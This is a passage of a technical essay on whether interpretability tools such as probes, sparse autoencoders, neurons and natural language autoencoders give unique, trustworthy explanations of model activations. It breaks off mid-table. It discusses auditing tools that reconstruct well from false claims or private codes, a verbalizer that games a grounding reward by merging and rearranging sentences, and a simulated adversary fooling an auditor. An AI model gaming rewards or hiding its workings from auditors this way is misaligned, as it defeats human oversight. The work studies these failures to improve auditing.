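In one trial, linear probes tried to read from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. However, the test could not distinguish BERT from copies with random weights at any layer, although BERT's advantage grew in the later layers. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the test distinguished BERT from the copies only in the middle layers. Random layers preserve a good deal of information about the words that enter them, so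 a probe can succeed even where the network has learned nothing. BERT can still contain the information a probe finds, but much of it was already in the input.

Labels for SAE features have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs get similar label scores whether they are fitted to random or trained transformers. A label can therefore accurately predict when a feature is active without describing anything the model learned to compute. An explanation that passes the random-network test still might not be unique, because an incompatible explanation could also pass.

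### One activation, two readings

SAEs add another source of ambiguity because their dictionaries contain more directions than an activation has entries. Take an invented dictionary with three directions:

- legal language: (1, 0)
- apology: (0, 1)
- refusal: (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (1.6, 0.8) can be written as 1 × legal language + 1 × refusal or as 1.6 × legal language + 0.8 × apology. Each sum uses two directions and leaves no error. An auditor looking for signs that the model is about to refuse would find one only in the first sum.

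The standard SAE loss would be lower for the first reading, because its coefficients add up to 2 and the second's add up to 2.4. This rule breaks ties but isn't evidence about the model. Many recent SAEs, called TopK SAEs, don't have it. They allow a fixed number of directions instead, so the two readings tie.

The dictionary also changes between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of the two runs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

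Some of the unshared features had excellent labels. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run was labelled as responding to characters inside longer, often non-English words. By contrast, both runs had a feature for adverbs such as "often", with nearly identical labels. Features that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but a good score did not show that another run would find the same feature. SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. This would be expected if the penalty helps to select among solutions that otherwise fit equally well, though other differences between the designs could also explain it.

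A larger experiment found higher agreement between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The higher agreement may partly reflect a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule.

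Removing the unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often find the same region but represent it with different axes. This resembles the Gaussian test-score example, where the data determined the cloud of points but not the two abilities.

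A feature's label helps predict whether the feature is stable. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones, and GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. Features whose labels described phrases or broader meanings were more often stable. An SAE built from the most stable features of many runs reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, so it seems possible to remove much of the ambiguity with little loss in reconstruction quality.

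### Conditions for an identifiable dictionary

Even with a stable dictionary, the reading of an activation can vary, because an SAE must also select which directions to use for each activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries never determine this selection uniquely. For such a dictionary, any continuous encoder (the part of the SAE that selects the directions) that sometimes uses every direction has an equally accurate alternative that selects different directions for some inputs. Two auditors could therefore share a dictionary, agree on every label and still read different concepts from the same activation.

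They also prove a positive result. Write $D$ for the dictionary and $z$ for the list of coefficients, which they call a code. The main condition is that for some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ built from the directions that any two observed codes use between them. In other words, directions that appear in real codes must not nearly cancel or duplicate one another.

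It is easy to see why this helps when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$ each reconstruct an activation to within a distance $r$. Their reconstructions are then at most $2r$ apart, and applying the condition to $z - z'$ gives

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

If the reconstructions are perfect, the codes must be identical. The invented dictionary fails the condition because the difference between its two codes, (1, 0, 1) and (1.6, 0.8, 0), has a squared length of 2, but multiplying that difference by the dictionary gives zero.

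Recovering the dictionary as well requires varied data. Directions must appear in enough different combinations, so that no two always occur together, and their strengths must vary. If all these conditions hold and reconstruction is accurate for almost every activation, two training runs must find nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. The difference between them shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

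Nelson and colleagues built SAEs to meet these conditions more closely. They allowed negative coefficients, penalised overlapping directions, and used an encoder that refines its choice in several steps. On artificial data with a known dictionary, agreement between two runs was 0.997, compared with 0.11 for an ordinary TopK SAE. They measured agreement as the number of directions that both runs used, divided by the number that either used.

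On real activations from Pythia-160M, the ordinary SAE scored 0.40, which means about 23 of the 40 directions in each code matched. Allowing negative coefficients raised the score to 0.63, or about 31 matches, but the version with all three changes fell to 0.375, even though it reconstructed activations best. The researchers suspect that training fails to reach the best solutions. Lower reconstruction error may also fail to bring more agreement for NLAs.

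### Neurons as natural units

One way to avoid choosing a dictionary is to use the model's own neurons, the hidden units inside each MLP. Each neuron computes a number from the residual stream and adds a fixed direction back to the stream in proportion to that number. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons into new combinations would generally change what the network computes. The neurons therefore have preferred axes, unlike the residual stream. Using them also doesn't require training a second model.

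Researchers turned away from neurons because they seemed too messy. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls a 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of room. Cammarata now thinks that weak tools and ordinary learning failures misled researchers. Based on early checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function.

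*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical companion paper, reports three tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, called experts.

1. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.
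2. When the team traced what causes each neuron to fire and what its output affects, most neurons had either one role or one role that was far more important than the rest.
3. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Predicting a neuron's activation token by token from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

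Arora, Wu and colleagues similarly found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs. However, the sparsity figure from Tigges and colleagues, 7.8% of active neurons, comes from one model and leaves out an expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai (2026) included that expert in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%, which is still a small share.

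The description tests are stronger evidence than a label score alone, since the simulated activations have to work inside the model. They can show that a description is good, but they don't show that it is the only good one. The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of uniqueness because random text is easy to rule out. "Legal citations" and "abbreviated country names in legal citations" might both pass that test. Results are also best for a neuron's strongest activations, so two descriptions could predict the same strong activations but different weak ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

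A neuron can also have one description for what activates it and another for what it does, so choosing the neuron does not settle the description. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" when the model recalls either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap are still optimistic about neurons, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

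Méloux and colleagues' where-then-what search found hundreds of interpretations per circuit, even though it assigned each logic gate to a single neuron, which is already a natural unit. Language models have to handle far more varied inputs, which probably rules out many alternative interpretations, but nobody can enumerate the ones that remain.

Describing neurons also doesn't directly explain what a residual-stream activation means, which is the purpose of an NLA. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks the residual stream compresses concepts through superposition but doesn't expect neurons to do so. A list of what every neuron added to an activation would be far too long to read. inneratom-ai found that keeping the largest Gemma 3 model's loss within 2.9% of normal takes about 286,000 neurons per token across all layers, compared with 14,000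 in the smallest model. A readable explanation would have to omit or group nearly all of them, and different ways of doing so could produce different texts.

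## Experiments that change the starting texts

Training two SAEs with different random seeds shows how much a feature dictionary depends on chance. A similar test for an NLA is to change the texts that Claude writes for the warm start, keep everything else the same, and compare the finished explanations. If training for reconstruction led to a single answer, the starting texts would eventually stop affecting the explanations. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner ran this test in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), using Anthropic's released training code.

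Zhang and Turner explained activations from Qwen2.5-7B, and their only significant change to the released settings was to use 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Claude wrote two or three short paragraphs for each passage. After the warm start, they ran about 780 iterations of reinforcement learning, with explanations limited to 150 tokens. With Claude's usual texts, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70. Anthropic had reached 0.75 with the full set of documents, and Zhang and Turner attribute the gap to their smaller dataset.

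### Love and hatred of Carthage

The simplest change was to add the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every text. The Roman senator Cato the Elder is famous for this demand, and nobody would expect Qwen to share it, so it would be hard to argue that the sentence reflected Qwen's own views. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence, but within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning it had disappeared from all of them.

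Zhang and Turner then tried an opinion that was harder to separate from the content. They told Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions. For example, when a passage broke off at "21 of the", Claude compared the expected list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did. At the end there were 2 mentions in 1,000 explanations; neither was admiring, and one was a guess about Carthage College.

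Training will probably remove a bias in how Claude expresses things if the bias is the same for every passage and doesn't help reconstruction.

### Starting from false statements

In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the features that matter for predicting the next words and then write nonsense "related to the features but 100% false". One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and ended with the word "wheat". Claude wrote that the passage traced arpilleras to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, and that "wheat" closed a digression about Japanese pottery. Claude gave the last word correctly here, as it did in almost all of its false texts. The false texts contained some other true statements, such as a description of a library thesaurus as a cataloguing document.

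With these texts, the NLA's FVE after the warm start was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 with the usual texts. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70 respectively.

The 0.61 score probably overstates what the warm start achieved. It seems to measure how well the reconstructor does on Claude's own texts, which are better than the verbalizer's. In a later run with the usual texts, the full round trip from activation to text and back scored only 0.35 after the warm start, in line with the 0.3 to 0.4 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. Reinforcement learning therefore probably contributed much more than the rise from 0.61 to 0.70 suggests.

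To measure accuracy, Zhang and Turner ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim against the passage. Zhang and Turner call a claim that is right about the passage "plausible" rather than "true", because nobody knows the correct description of Qwen's computation.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible claims from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLA that started from false texts, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the NLA that started from the usual texts. After this training, the two NLAs had almost the same reconstruction score, but the share of plausible claims was about eleven times as high in the second.

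The two NLAs' explanations of one passage look less different than these figures suggest. The passage recommends using a technique called Manual Resistance after a set on a squat machine, and breaks off at "a manual exer". The usual NLA described it as "Exercise kinesiotherapy rehabilitation marketing", which is partly right. The NLA with the false start wrongly described it as "a book on exercise book design". Both explanations include invented quotations, and both correctly state that the passage ends partway through a word beginning with "exer".

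If true remarks like the one about "exer" are common, 0.7% seems very low, since the judge had instructions to be generous with partial credit. The judge may have rejected such remarks because they were attached to false statements, or the percentage may count only claims that are entirely right. The comparison between the NLAs is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same judge scored both with the same instructions.

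### Why training removes some text and keeps the rest

A sentence that appears in every explanation uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another, so training favours texts that use those tokens for something more useful. The metaphors about Carthage disappeared for a similar reason, since shorter wording could convey the useful information attached to them.

A false statement can be useful to the reconstructor if it changes with the passage. Suppose that passages are equally often about knitting, football, law and cooking, and that Claude always describes them as being about pottery, chess, medicine and gardening respectively. The false label provides two bits of information about the topic, as many as the correct label would, whereas the sentence about Carthage provides none. A reconstructor trained on these pairs learns to produce a knitting activation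 when it reads "pottery". If the verbalizer then wrote "knitting" in one explanation, the reconstructor might do worse, because it had learned to associate knitting activations with "pottery".

Claude's false texts were less regular than this, but they were far from random. Zhang and Turner had asked for nonsense related to the real features, so the invented details often belonged to the right general subject, such as pottery for a passage about crafts. The experiment shows that an NLA can do well with false texts related to the passage, but not that unrelated ones would work equally well.

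The KL penalty probably also helped to preserve the false statements. But it favoured keeping the sentence about Carthage just as much, and training removed that sentence quickly. A small gain in reconstruction was evidently enough to outweigh the penalty there. Correcting the false texts would have been harder, because the verbalizer would have had to change most of its output, not just drop one sentence.

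### Which words carry the score

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why an NLA can reconstruct activations well while writing almost nothing true. The first is that most of the reconstruction accuracy comes from a few true fragments, especially the last token of the passage, which even the false texts usually quoted correctly.

*Some observations about NLA explanations* describes 40,000 explanations written by Anthropic's NLA for Gemma-3-12B. Nearly all have three parts, which describe the type of document, quote the context and discuss the last token. Deleting the part about the last token damaged reconstruction much more than deleting the first two parts, which had fairly little effect. Activations at whole words were easier to reconstruct than those at spaces and punctuation marks, perhaps because a word such as "rhythmic" reveals much of what the model is processing.

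Zhang and Turner tested the idea in a side experiment by keeping only the final paragraph of Claude's usual texts. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations, close to the full version's 0.70. This fits with Bazzani and Mossing's results, in which a reconstructor trained on the last twelve tokens of each passage scored fairly high. If most of the score depends on the end of the passage, an NLA can be wrong about nearly everything else and lose only a few points.

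The second suggestion is that the false claims vary with the passage in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's favourite animal by training on numbers the other model chose. Claude's choice of falsehoods might likewise depend on the passage in ways a person wouldn't notice.

This too has some support. In the experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B that replaced names, numbers and quotations, these details mattered a great deal for reconstruction, even though most were false. *Some observations about NLA explanations* also mentions a test that replaced a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen explanation. This consistently made reconstruction worse than deleting the paragraph did, so the reconstructor responds to the content of the less important paragraphs.

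Other models may also be able to decode the pattern. Denamganaï cites work by Anurin on released NLAs whose explanations rely heavily on invented quotations. A reconstructor for a different model could still use these explanations, with a loss equivalent to roughly 20–60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the information in them must therefore come from associations that both models share, such as the association between a style of quotation and a type of document. It would be useful to know whether the same holds for an NLA that started from false texts.

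Both suggestions could be true, and the main experiment cannot show how much each contributes. One could find out by deleting the final paragraph from the explanations produced by the NLA with the false start. If the FVE stayed well above zero, the other false claims would have to carry information.

### Starting from quotations or from nothing

In the comments under the post, a reader asked what would happen if the warm start used the last few sentences or tokens of the passage instead of Claude's descriptions. The reply describes two new NLAs, one warm-started on the usual texts and the other on quoting the last 64 tokens. When given the exact tokens, the quoting NLA's reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81, higher than any finished NLA in the study. But its verbalizer was very bad at producing those tokens, so the round trip scored only 0.19 after the warm start. Reinforcement learning raised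 this to 0.67, indistinguishable from the other new NLA's score.

The finished explanations read like imitations of the passages. A quotation from Aristophanes about learning from enemies became an old-fashioned reflection on friendship that correctly ended with "better for". A passage about paleo recipes became different text about paleo recipes that also ended on the right token. This fits Chalnev's guess in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that training reinforces whichever approach the verbalizer starts with, though one quick run is limited evidence.

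| Starting texts | Final FVE | Finished explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's usual descriptions | 0.70 | 7.6% of claims plausible |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% of claims plausible |
| Only Claude's paragraph about the last token | 0.67, after 540 iterations | No plausibility figure |
| The last 64 tokens of the passage | 0.67 | Imitations of the passage, often with the right tone and last token |
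| Claude's usual descriptions, later run | About 0.67 | No plausibility figure |

The two runs with the usual texts differ in FVE by about 0.03, which is more than the difference between the true and false starts. The reply suggests that this may come from randomness in reinforcement learning. If so, FVE is not a reliable way to tell which NLA had learned from false statements.

Anthropic's early runs went further by omitting the warm start, although they weren't a controlled experiment. Some produced garbled text while the FVE rose, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report how many did this or how high the scores went. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the explanations stay in fluent English because of the warm start and the KL penalty. The false start also shows that an NLA can keep writing fluent English while almost everything it writes is wrong.

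### Why the ordinary NLA became less accurate

The fall from 21% to 7.6% may matter more to auditors than the experiment that started from false texts, since nobody would deliberately train an NLA that way for practical use. The fall also seems to conflict with the results for the Claude NLAs, whose rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline. They retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and used a different judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to check the claims. In all three, false or unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose. A combined index of these problems correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Two quantities that both rise during training will often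 correlate strongly, so these results don't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims. But the decline is clearly not limited to one model or to Zhang and Turner's judge.

The explanations also became more informative. Lek and colleagues used pairs of passages such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a language model who had lent the book. They compared the probability the model gave to the right answer when it read the correct explanation with the probability when it read the other passage's explanation. The average log ratio of these probabilities started between 0.6 and 1.1 and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates.

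Training can add both information and false claims to explanations if it replaces vague statements with specific guesses. "A historical text" is unlikely to be false but barely helps reconstruction, whereas "a chronicle of King Jungjong's reign" helps if the period is right, even when the passage never mentions the king. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the number of false claims fell, apparently because the explanations had become vaguer and more hedged.

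Lek and colleagues then changed the reward while keeping the verbalizer's usual warm start. The ordinary reward has a blind spot. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation rules out up and down. The reader has learned something, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than before. For activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

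$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that receive text $z$. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, instead rewards a text for helping a model to remove random noise from the activation. Given a noisy activation that could have come from either up or right, the explanation now helps by eliminating up.

With this reward, the final share of false or unsupported claims was 72% instead of 84% for Qwen, 61% instead of 78% for Gemma, and 73% instead of 81% for Apertus. On average, the explanations remained about as useful for answering questions. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the lower shares to the reward alone. If the effect is real, the starting texts do not fully determine how accurate an NLA becomes, although most claims were false or unsupported under either reward.

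### A larger test of the starting texts

Zhang and Turner acknowledge that they studied one small, fairly old model with a reduced dataset. They report one run of each main experiment, so small differences are hard to interpret. The accuracy difference between 7.6% and 0.7% is probably too large to be chance, but it could shrink in a larger model. The Claude Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate claims than theirs, and nobody has published a version of it that started from false texts.

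Starting from false texts also changed several things at once. The verbalizer learned to write false statements, the reconstructor learned to read them, and the KL penalty then favoured the verbalizer's new behaviour. Any of these changes could have kept the explanations false.

A better experiment would use a larger open model, such as Gemma-3-27B, with the full 100,000 documents and at least three seeds for each of four warm starts:

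1. Claude's usual descriptions.
2. Equally accurate descriptions that concentrate on something else, such as the writer's aims instead of the next words.
3. False descriptions that also get the last token wrong.
4. Claude's usual descriptions, shuffled so that each activation comes with the text for another passage.

The shuffled texts would teach the verbalizer to write in the usual style without teaching it which description belongs to which activation. Any later accuracy would have to come from reconstruction training and the models' original weights. At the speed Anthropic reported for this model, reinforcement learning for the twelve runs would take about 18 days on sixteen H100 processors.

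The main comparison should be between the explanations themselves. If explanations of the same passage from two NLAs with different warm starts contradict each other no more often than those from two NLAs that differ only in their seed, the starting texts no longer matter. If they contradict each other much more often at the same FVE, the starting texts determine the claims in the explanations. This comparison needs several seeds. Bazzani and Mossing trained three for each main design, and one of their tests still varied too much between seeds to compare the designs.

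A few extra runs could separate the causes. Researchers could pair a verbalizer trained on true texts with a reconstructor trained on false ones, and the reverse, and measure the KL penalty from the original language model in every run. They could also score each explanation with a separately trained reconstructor, as Dingeto does, which would remove the advantage of texts that work only with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer.

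A judge could still check only the explanations' statements about the passage. To test whether the starting texts also determine the content of an NLA's explanations of a model's hidden knowledge or aims, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on models whose knowledge and aims they already know.

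## Models with known contents, and training that makes explanations checkable

A judge can compare an explanation with the input text, but cannot see which parts of that text the activation retained. Dingeto avoided this problem by training tiny language models on templated stories, so that every fact in a story is known and some facts cannot be in the activation. In this setting, an NLA developed misleading wording even though its starting texts were true.

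### Stories written from a template

A program fills five blanks in each story with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, each chosen from a short list. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, juggles, and then finds a bead. A word search can show whether a claim about the story is true.

Dingeto trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 120,000 of these stories and read one activation from the middle of each story. By that point the model has processed the name, place and object. It uses the name again later, so the activation retains it, while the place and object partly fade. The activation cannot contain the activity or the ending, because the model has not reached them. A second template, about a customer in a marketplace, has lists of different lengths, two sentence patterns and a varying reading position.

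The verbalizer and reconstructor start from a language model with 500 million parameters. Their warm start uses true descriptions of whole stories, so it teaches the verbalizer to fill all five blanks, including the two that it can only guess. Later rounds train the verbalizer on whichever of its own texts give the best reconstructions and refit the reconstructor.

### Grounded claims that are false

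Dingeto scores a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ of an activation $h$ by

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

where the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To find out whether a claim is grounded, Dingeto replaces its key word with another from the same list and measures how far the score falls. In the example below, a fall of more than 0.05 counts as grounded. The explanation of Mia's story scored 0.94, although four of its five claims are false.

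| Blank | Story | Explanation | Fall in score when the word changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

"Shell" is an ordinary invention that the reconstructor does not use. "Market", "mirror" and "paint" are more troubling because the reconstruction gets worse without them. "Paint" cannot describe anything in the activation, so it must carry some other information. The explanation contains no example of the fourth possible result, a claim that is both true and grounded.

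All five standard training runs, three with stories and two with marketplaces, produced false but grounded wording. In the affected blanks, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. For example, the gap would be 0.80 if the reconstruction depended on the word in 90% of explanations and the word was right in 10%. The average reconstruction scores of these runs, 0.71 to 0.86, did not reveal the problem.

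A likely cause is that the verbalizer has to name a place even when the activation retains little information about it. If the verbalizer tends to write "market" for activations that are similar in another way, the reconstructor can learn to treat "market" as a sign of that similarity. Ordinary training produced this relabelling of a few words without anyone rewarding it.

Lost information explains only part of the verbalizer's errors. In the marketplace runs, probes read some of the partly faded facts correctly 55–72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. The activation fully retained one fact, yet in the worst run only 44% of explanations stated it correctly.

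### Reading the text with a different reconstructor

If only the jointly trained reconstructor can decode a word's false use, the word should be useless to another reconstructor. Dingeto tested this with an independent reconstructor trained without the audited verbalizer's texts. The share of grounded claims in the affected blanks fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, which rules out the possibility that the second reconstructor was simply worse. The result also held when the independent reconstructor was trained on descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order of facts. This is strong evidence that the false words were private codes.

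Codes may form more easily in this setting than in a real NLA, because the reconstructor was not a copy of the target model and so did not start with the target's associations between words and activations. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two released NLAs. The test was to pick a true account of a conversation from slightly altered ones. Either the NLA's own reconstructor or one from another NLA family was used to compare each account with the NLA's explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse. For Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better when the true account appeared in its original wording, which suggests some private convention.

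An explanation can pass a swap and still be false, because the swap only detects conventions confined to one pair of models. A false convention shared by many models would go undetected.

### Two repairs that fail

Training the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions is one possible fix, but it can erase information that the reconstructor misses. Suppose an activation is (3, 2), where the second number encodes the object, and the reconstructor recovers only the first number and returns (3, 0). The easiest way to close the distance is to shrink the 2 to 0, which makes the reconstruction perfect but erases the object. Dingeto found that this happened at every training strength tested. Newly trained probes could no longer read the facts either, although the model predicted the stories as well as before.

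The other fix is to reward the verbalizer for grounded claims. Dingeto tried this on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with two training methods. Both raised the reward, but a separate claim-by-claim check found that about 2% of specific claims were grounded both before and after training. The verbalizer had raised the reward by merging and rearranging sentences, which changed what the reward counted. Even a reward that worked as intended would be risky, because it could favor a private code, which is grounded by definition.

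An auditor could instead leave the NLA unchanged and check its claims with a probe, but this works only while the probe matches the model. When Dingeto continued training a target model, old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, and probes from one training run detected nothing in another. The activations still contained the information, since a linear map plus a shift, fitted on about 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations, restored the probes in all nine cases. This map resembles the linear map in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues.

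### Training the target model to keep chosen facts readable

Dingeto's own repair, called RECAP, changes the target model during its training. It adds small linear predictors, or heads, that read chosen facts from the activation, and trains them together with the model to minimise a combined cost:

$$C(\theta, \phi) = C_{\text{text}}(\theta) + w\,C_{\text{heads}}(\theta, \phi).$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text with weights $\theta$. The second is the loss for predicting the correct facts from the activation, using heads with weights $\phi$, and $w$ sets its importance. To lower the second loss, the model has to store the chosen facts in a form a linear predictor can read. The model could adapt to the particular heads, so Dingeto measures success only with new probes.

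In the template stories and marketplaces, new probes read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats, so it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. Their claims were grounded under both reconstructors, and no private codes appeared. In Mia's story, the explanation now got the forest and the compass right, and changing either word lowered the score by more than 0.3.

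The verbalizer still made up details it had no way to recover. For example, it ended Mia's story with an acorn instead of a bead. Across 400 stories, 706 of its 800 claims about activities and endings were false, compared with 698 for the ordinary model. But changing these false claims hardly affected the score, so an auditor could recognise them as ungrounded.

The iVAE of Khemakhem and colleagues uses an extra observed variable, such as a school year, to help recover hidden variables that already exist. RECAP's labels instead make the model store a chosen fact and determine which direction represents it, so nobody has to infer the direction's meaning afterwards. The labels don't reveal what an ordinary activation meant.

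They also make the warm start more informative. When the activation reliably contains the place, a true description of the story is also a true description of the activation, so supervised training can connect the word "forest" to that activation. This may be why the codes disappeared, but it doesn't explain why, in one set of runs, applying RECAP to a single fact prevented codes in the other blanks too. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to those blanks and did not isolate the reason they didn't.

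### Results on a pretrained model

Dingeto also continued training Pythia-160M on ordinary text. The heads had to predict which of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which token stood eight positions back. The table compares this model with one trained the same way without the heads. The first and last rows give the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

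| Measure | Without heads | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe ranks words that occurred above words that did not | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in explanations that really occurred | 6% | 44% |
| Words in explanations that are grounded (threshold 0.02) | 48% | 78% |
| Words that occurred and that the explanations mention | 7% | 29% |
| Probe ranks the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |

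The heads raised the prediction loss by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which means the correct token received 13–18% less probability on average. A simple version of the heads also failed completely with 512 words. Most of the words are absent from any given passage, so the heads could achieve a low loss by always predicting "absent". Dingeto fixed this by giving the rare positive cases more weight.

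The clean result from the template stories carried over only in part. More than half of the words the verbalizer named had not occurred, and the share of grounded words still exceeded the share of true ones by 0.33, compared with 0.42 without RECAP. A probe, set to find as many of the words as the verbalizer did, was right about 80% of the time, so the activation contained the facts that the NLA failed to put reliably into words. Dingeto tried a larger language model, a direct reward for truth and several other changes to the NLA, but none closed the gap.

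The probe is therefore the more trustworthy of the two, even against deliberate deception. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with whichever false word keeps the reconstruction score highest. The best false word lowered the score by only 0.022, compared with 0.173 for a random one. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while the ordinary model's probe performed at chance.

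This protection depends on choosing the facts in advance. For common words outside the chosen 64, the RECAP probe was no better than the ordinary one. An auditor worried about an unforeseen goal would not have known to include it. Adding RECAP to a finished model also requires further training, so the audited model is no longer the original one. Most of the gain disappeared after 250 steps of fine-tuning without the heads, although using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it.

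A fact that can be read from an activation may also have no influence on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activation that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP can therefore verify that an activation stores something, but not that the model uses it.

### Explanations that the target model can score

A claim such as "the passage is about trademarks" needs a reconstructor or a judge to score it, but one can score an example passage about trademarks by running the target model on it and comparing the activations directly. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write such passages. They call the model a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM).

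The MAEM starts as a copy of the target model and receives a direction $v$, which may be an activation, an SAE feature or any other vector of the right size. It writes a text $x$, and the unchanged target model then processes that text. The score is the best match at any token:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x)),$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$. Training begins with eight million pairs of directions and matching texts, and continues with reinforcement learning on this score. No other model writes descriptions for a warm start.

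This design removes the kind of relabelling that affects an NLA. If the MAEM wrote about copyright whenever it received a trademark activation, the target model would produce copyright activations and the score would fall, because nothing in training teaches the target to undo the swap. De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that the MAEM could still produce strange text whose activations happen to match, but on average an independent language model assigned slightly higher probability to the MAEM's texts than to the original passages.

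One MAEM was tested on layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B against an NLA for the same layer and a search through 10 million tokens of web text.

| Test | MAEM | NLA | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
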